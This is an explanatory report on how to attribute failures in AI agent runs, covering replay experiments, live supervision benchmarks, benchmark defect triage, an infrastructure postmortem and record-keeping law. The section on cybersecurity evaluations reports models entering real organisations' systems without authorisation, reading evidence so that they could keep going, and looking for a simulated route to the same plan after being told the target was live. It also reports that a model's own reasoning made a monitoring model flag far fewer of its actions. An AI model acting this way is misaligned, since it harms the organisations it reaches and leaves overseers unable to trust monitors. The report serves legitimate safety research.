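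The tools for restoring a state can fail silently too. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored an AppWorld database by copying its files back, the program went on using an older copy in memory and gave no error. They noticed only because they compared the restored contents with the saved ones.

### Hosted models and actions in the world

Even with a perfect snapshot, a developer cannot reliably reproduce a hosted model's exact words. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model on an outside company's servers, and none of four pairs of responses matched. On servers they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs are very few, but there are known reasons to expect mismatches. Shah notes that a hosted model's output can vary with rounding and with how many other requests the server is handling, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A provider can also change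 or withdraw a model. A team that expects to investigate old runs therefore has a reason to use a model it can store.

Running several continuations for both the repair and the placebo largely solves the problem of exact wording, because the comparison is between success rates, not texts. This does not help if the model has changed since the original run. The placebo would then measure the new model's chance of recovery, and a repair might work only because the new model is better at the later steps.

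Actions outside the computer are harder to replay. Replaying the clinic's run five times with the real mail service would send patients five more sets of letters. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope and uses simulated ones, and Bonagiri and colleagues store web results so that a rerun gets the same pages. The clinic could use a simulated mail service that records each letter without sending it. But if the real service dropped everything after the fiftieth letter and the simulated one did not, a repair would appear to work in the replay but fail in practice.

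The clinic would also need its database as it was on the day of the run. It could keep a daily copy, but it would then be storing more medical records for longer.

DoVer suggests that adding replay to an existing system takes considerable work. The published logs of failed runs contained only the agents' messages, which weren't enough to restart the runs. Ma and colleagues had to run the tasks again with software that saved the agents' state at each step, and they describe the engineering effort as substantial in both systems they adapted.

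### Cheap guesses and executed tests

Replay also takes far more model calls than reading the run, which a judge can do in one. The ReplayRCA study, including its second track and development work, used 66,074 model calls and 822 million input tokens. Testing one proposed repair takes ten continuations, so testing one at every step of a 66-step run would take 660, or about 22,000 model calls if each continuation ran to the original length. CausalFlow's repairs cost only 5 to 15 cents each, but its runs were short and most of its tests relied on predictions instead of execution.

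Pakhomov and Nijkamp nevertheless argue that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should show evidence from an executed test. They say a person or model who only reads a finished trace cannot tell what caused the failure from what merely occurred alongside it. They also want researchers to report how often a restored run matches the live one. In their survey of 41 papers on agent failures, which two language models coded from summaries, at most three had restored a working state mid-run and continued the same agent.

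The argument is strong for general claims, such as that most failures come from poor checking. A company may redesign a product because of such a claim, and a mistaken one could mislead everybody who relies on it. The argument is weaker for everyday debugging, where a wrong guess may waste ten minutes of a developer's time. The proposed standard also accepts estimates from less demanding methods if researchers have validated them against a representative set of executed tests.

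In ReplayRCA, two models that read the same run chose the same step in 62% of cases. When a model chose the step that was most popular among the others, its repair had an average effect of 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 for other steps. A vote among several readings therefore seems a reasonable way to decide where to replay first, but it is a poor substitute for the replay itself. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, in 87% of runs, but ranked eighth in repairing them.

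DoVer and REFLECT already combine the two, reading the trace to pick a step and then replaying the run to test it. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) tries to predict which points in a trace a replay would show to matter, so that a team with a limited budget can rank them without running any replays. If a judge narrows a 66-step run to three candidates, testing them takes 30 continuations instead of the 660 needed to test every step. But the true source may not be among the three, and the replays may still find a repair that works at a later step.

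For the clinic, one candidate is probably enough, since the 50 rows in the trace already point to the query. Replaying the run with a corrected query and a test mailbox would show whether that fix is sufficient or whether the 120 letters have another error.

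## What an overseer can establish

An overseer, meaning a person or model responsible for many runs, seldom has time to spend an afternoon replaying one failure, as a developer can, and has to rely on whatever records exist. Some overseers have to decide while a run is still going, before anyone knows whether it will fail.

### Supervising a run as it happens

ReplayRCA's second track tests live supervision in the same simulated shop. Canale and Soulis had five models supervise recorded runs step by step. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor received the run so far and the proposed action. It could allow the action or replace it, but could intervene only once per run. The researchers scored each replacement by replay against a placebo, as in the other track, and deducted 5 points for every intervention.

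The 87 runs were the 62 failures and 25 runs that normally succeed, and the supervisor was not told which kind it was watching.

| Supervisor | Effect on failing runs (points) | Failing runs interrupted | Good runs interrupted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
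| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

All five supervisors interrupted nearly every failing run, so the scores depended mostly on when they stepped in and what they did. Only three of the ten differences between pairs of supervisors were statistically significant. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, did as well as any other supervisor, although it had produced 41 of the 62 failures. A supervisor can apparently catch mistakes that its own model makes, at least when it reasons at length before each decision.

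The supervisors don't appear to have guessed the outcome from the agent's style. Every failure came from three weaker agents and most of the good runs came from a stronger one, so supervisors who relied on style would probably have interrupted the weaker agents' good runs more often than the stronger agent's. They interrupted 8% of the weaker agents' good runs and 18% of the stronger agent's.

GPT-6.1 Sol came last in the live test, although it was among the better models at explaining the same failures afterwards. Its repairs had an effect of 45.2 points when it read the finished run and 30.6 points when it watched live. The 95% interval for that gap is 5 to 23 points. None of the three other models that took both tests showed a clear gap.

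Sol tended to step in early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read something, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. An agent that has just read the refund policy can still issue the wrong refund. A live supervisor also has less information than a reviewer of a finished run, because it does not know whether or how the run will fail.

In this test, 71% of the runs were heading for failure, far more than would be expected in most working pipelines. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 runs would fail. At the rates in the table, Gemini 3.8 Flash would interrupt about 19 of them and 78 good runs, and the benefit would still exceed the 5-point penalties. GPT-6 Luna would interrupt about 314 good runs, and the penalties would be about two and a half times the benefit. These figures are rough because each false-alarm rate is based on 25 runs.

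The interruptions themselves did almost no harm in this one simulated office, where the agent usually finished the task anyway. That may not hold elsewhere.

### Model, tool, harness or task

An overseer who knows that a run failed still has to work out which part of the system to change, and often the model is not at fault. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test for agents, and found defects in 28 of them. When they corrected these defects, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, so the defects had distorted comparisons between agents less than explanations of why an agent had failed.

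*Verifying the Verifiers*, by Hu, Shukla and Huang, presents AutoTriage, a system in which a judge investigates a failed coding run and decides whether the agent or the task was at fault. The researchers tried three models as judges with three levels of access: text only, read-only access as an agent, and a sandbox (an isolated computer) where the judge could run code and tests.

The best set-up, GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox, scored 0.833 for agreement with human labels, where 1 is perfect. People scored 0.929 for agreement with one another. These scores correct for chance, so if half of the failures were task defects, 0.833 would correspond to matching verdicts in about 92% of cases. Being able to run code did not help every model equally.

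The weaker models tended to attribute the agent's failures to the task and to produce plausible justifications for what the agent had done. A developer who used such a judge to choose training data would discard real agent mistakes as defective tasks. A second version of *Verifying the Verifiers* describes 158 human-labelled cases from two benchmarks with quite different rates of task defects, so this bias would do more harm on some benchmarks than on others.

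A judge can also be right that a task is defective without knowing why. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* tests agents on defects that benchmark authors later acknowledged. An agent using GPT-5.4 named the correct defect in roughly 35% to 60% of cases. Giving agents credit for saying only that something was wrong would overstate detection by up to 54 percentage points.

AutoTriage counts a broken environment as a task defect, so it doesn't separate the tool from the harness. An overseer can separate them by replacing one component and keeping the rest. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) ran 100 research tasks with eight combinations of model and harness for this purpose. If a failure recurs when the same model runs in a different harness, it probably comes from the model.

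The reverse inference is less secure. *ProbeAgent* (2026) found specific errors that persisted when the model version or the harness changed. Such an error might come from the task, but two versions of a model can also share a weakness. If the clinic tried a second model in step 1 and it also requested only one page, the prompt or the tool's documentation would become a more likely cause, but both models might just tend to request too few pages.

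Asking several judges doesn't remove the need for such tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats agreement among weak judges as a reason to investigate further, not as a verdict on the cause. It also recommends marking in the stored record which attribution a machine proposed and which one a person signed.

### Three bugs behind worse answers

In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the problem to three infrastructure bugs.

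| Bug | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer prompts | Anthropic counted the misrouted requests: 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour |
| Misconfigured servers | Stray Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious syntax errors in code | Engineers identified the faulty change and reversed it |
| Compiler bug | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | A short program reproduced the fault |

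Reproducing a fault is the most convincing of these, because other engineers can run the program and see the same wrong result. But even for the compiler bug, the strength of the evidence varied by model. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it had user reports consistent with the bug. For Sonnet 4, its engineers could not reproduce the fault after an extensive investigation, and they reversed the change as a precaution. The postmortem reports these cases separately, which is more useful than saying that one bug affected three models.

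An earlier workaround had hidden this bug, just as retries clear an error before anyone sees it. Engineers had added the workaround in December 2024 for a related problem. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, and that exposed the deeper fault. The bug was also hard to reproduce because its behaviour changed with the operations around it and with whether debugging tools were on.

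The investigation was slow partly because the three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. A routine change on August 29 sent more requests to the wrong servers, but Anthropic did not immediately connect it with the jump in complaints. The company's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

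The attribution to infrastructure is well supported overall, though the postmortem gives no measure of answer quality before and after each repair, and outsiders cannot check the routing counts.

### A misconfiguration and the models' conduct

A second Anthropic investigation reached a less definite conclusion. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", partly because the models had written that the systems they reached were simulated.

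In September, Anthropic revised that judgement. It had found a fourth incident, and now thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It still regarded the misconfiguration as the immediate cause, but it identified a second failure in how the models had acted. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had pursued the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence.

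In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 clearly described the results of its actions as signs of the real internet only 1% of the time. When Anthropic showed the same results one at a time to separate copies of the model, without the earlier conversation, the copies judged 79% of them to be from real systems. So the model could recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently during the task.

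Anthropic also replayed the run from a point just before the model committed to a harmful plan. Adding evidence that the connection was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model went outside the test environment in about 45% of replays both with and without the added evidence. If a mistaken belief that the connection was not real had fully explained the behaviour, weakening that belief should have reduced it. Telling the model outright that the system was live on the public internet did stop the original plan in every replay, but in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

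Replays also undermined a hopeful sign in the July report, where an internal research model had stopped once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic restarted that run from the same point and let it continue for up to ten actions, the model stopped only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck. But when the instructions offered a penalty-free way to abandon an impossible task, the same model took it in every replay soon after its original target had shut down. The test's instructions had therefore contributed to the model's behaviour, along with the open connection.

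Mythos 5's reasoning also misled an automated overseer. A monitoring model flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Full traces usually help an investigator, but an agent's explanation of its own actions can make a judge less accurate.

Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated. The models could also have prevented the harm by stopping. As with the clinic's short query and faulty completeness check, each failure was a cause, and correcting either would have been enough. A form that allows only one label would record only one of the two causes. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), for example, has a rule that a broken environment remains a non-model fault even if the agent also made mistakes. The rule protects a model from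 blame for a clumsy recovery, but here it would leave the models' conduct out of the record.

A separate case makes the misconfiguration look even less like a full explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

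The September findings have limits too. Edited transcripts may not reproduce the original conditions, other models graded most of the replays, and attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak evidence. Anthropic also could not find a single cause in training. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly turned up benign explanations, so it was not unreasonable to start with the July reading.

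Anthropic investigated itself in both reports. It has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which will have access to transcripts and staff. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers conduct, or at least review, the most serious investigations.

### Duties to keep records

An investigator can use only the records that someone kept, and in some fields the law sets a minimum for what must be kept. The EU's AI Act sets logging requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring and lending. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems.

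The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Anyone who depends on the date can confirm it in the version of the Act in force.

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep business communications for at least three years. Their electronic records must be unalterable or have an audit trail from which someone can recreate the original.

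Records like these could show that the clinic's pipeline opened 50 patients' files on a certain day, or exactly what a letter said. They do not have to include the prompt or the model's output, and they would not contain the names of 70 patients the database tool never returned. Keeping them for six months may also not be long enough for a failure like the clinic's. A pipeline that only sends reminders may not even count as high-risk.

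### From a wrong outcome to an answerable party

An overseer with limited records can still make useful claims if they do not go beyond the evidence. The claims below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome was wrong | A correct result from outside the run, or a rule that the result breaks | A separate count finds 120 overdue patients, and the mail tool sent 50 letters |
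| This step's output was wrong | The step's input and output, and a description of its job | The instructions asked for all overdue patients, and the query requested one page |
| Changing it would have fixed the run | Replays with the change and with the original action, from the same restored state | The corrected query leads to 120 letters and the original to 50 |
| This party is answerable | Who controlled the step, what they knew and what they had a duty to do | Messages show who knew about the 50-row limit and who agreed to handle it |

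Even the first claim can be hard to support when every component reports success. People found most of the failures in Wu's assistant by looking at what the user received. A live supervisor cannot make this claim because the outcome does not exist yet, so it can only flag that the next action looks wrong.

The third claim needs more evidence than the second but does not depend on it. Changing the clinic's format check would also have fixed the run, even though the check was not at fault. Reversing a change in a live system can also support the third claim, but less firmly than a replay with a placebo, because other things may change at the same time. When Anthropic reversed its faulty changes in September 2025, it was repairing three overlapping bugs within days of one another, so an improvement in user reports could not by itself have shown which repair worked.

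Neither a trace nor a replay can establish the fourth claim. Anthropic's July report attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests. It adds that Anthropic is approaching the fixes as if it were responsible, in keeping with blameless postmortems, which focus on repairs instead of fault. The organisations whose systems the models entered might still want to know which company should have checked the connection. They would need the contract and the messages between the two companies to find out.
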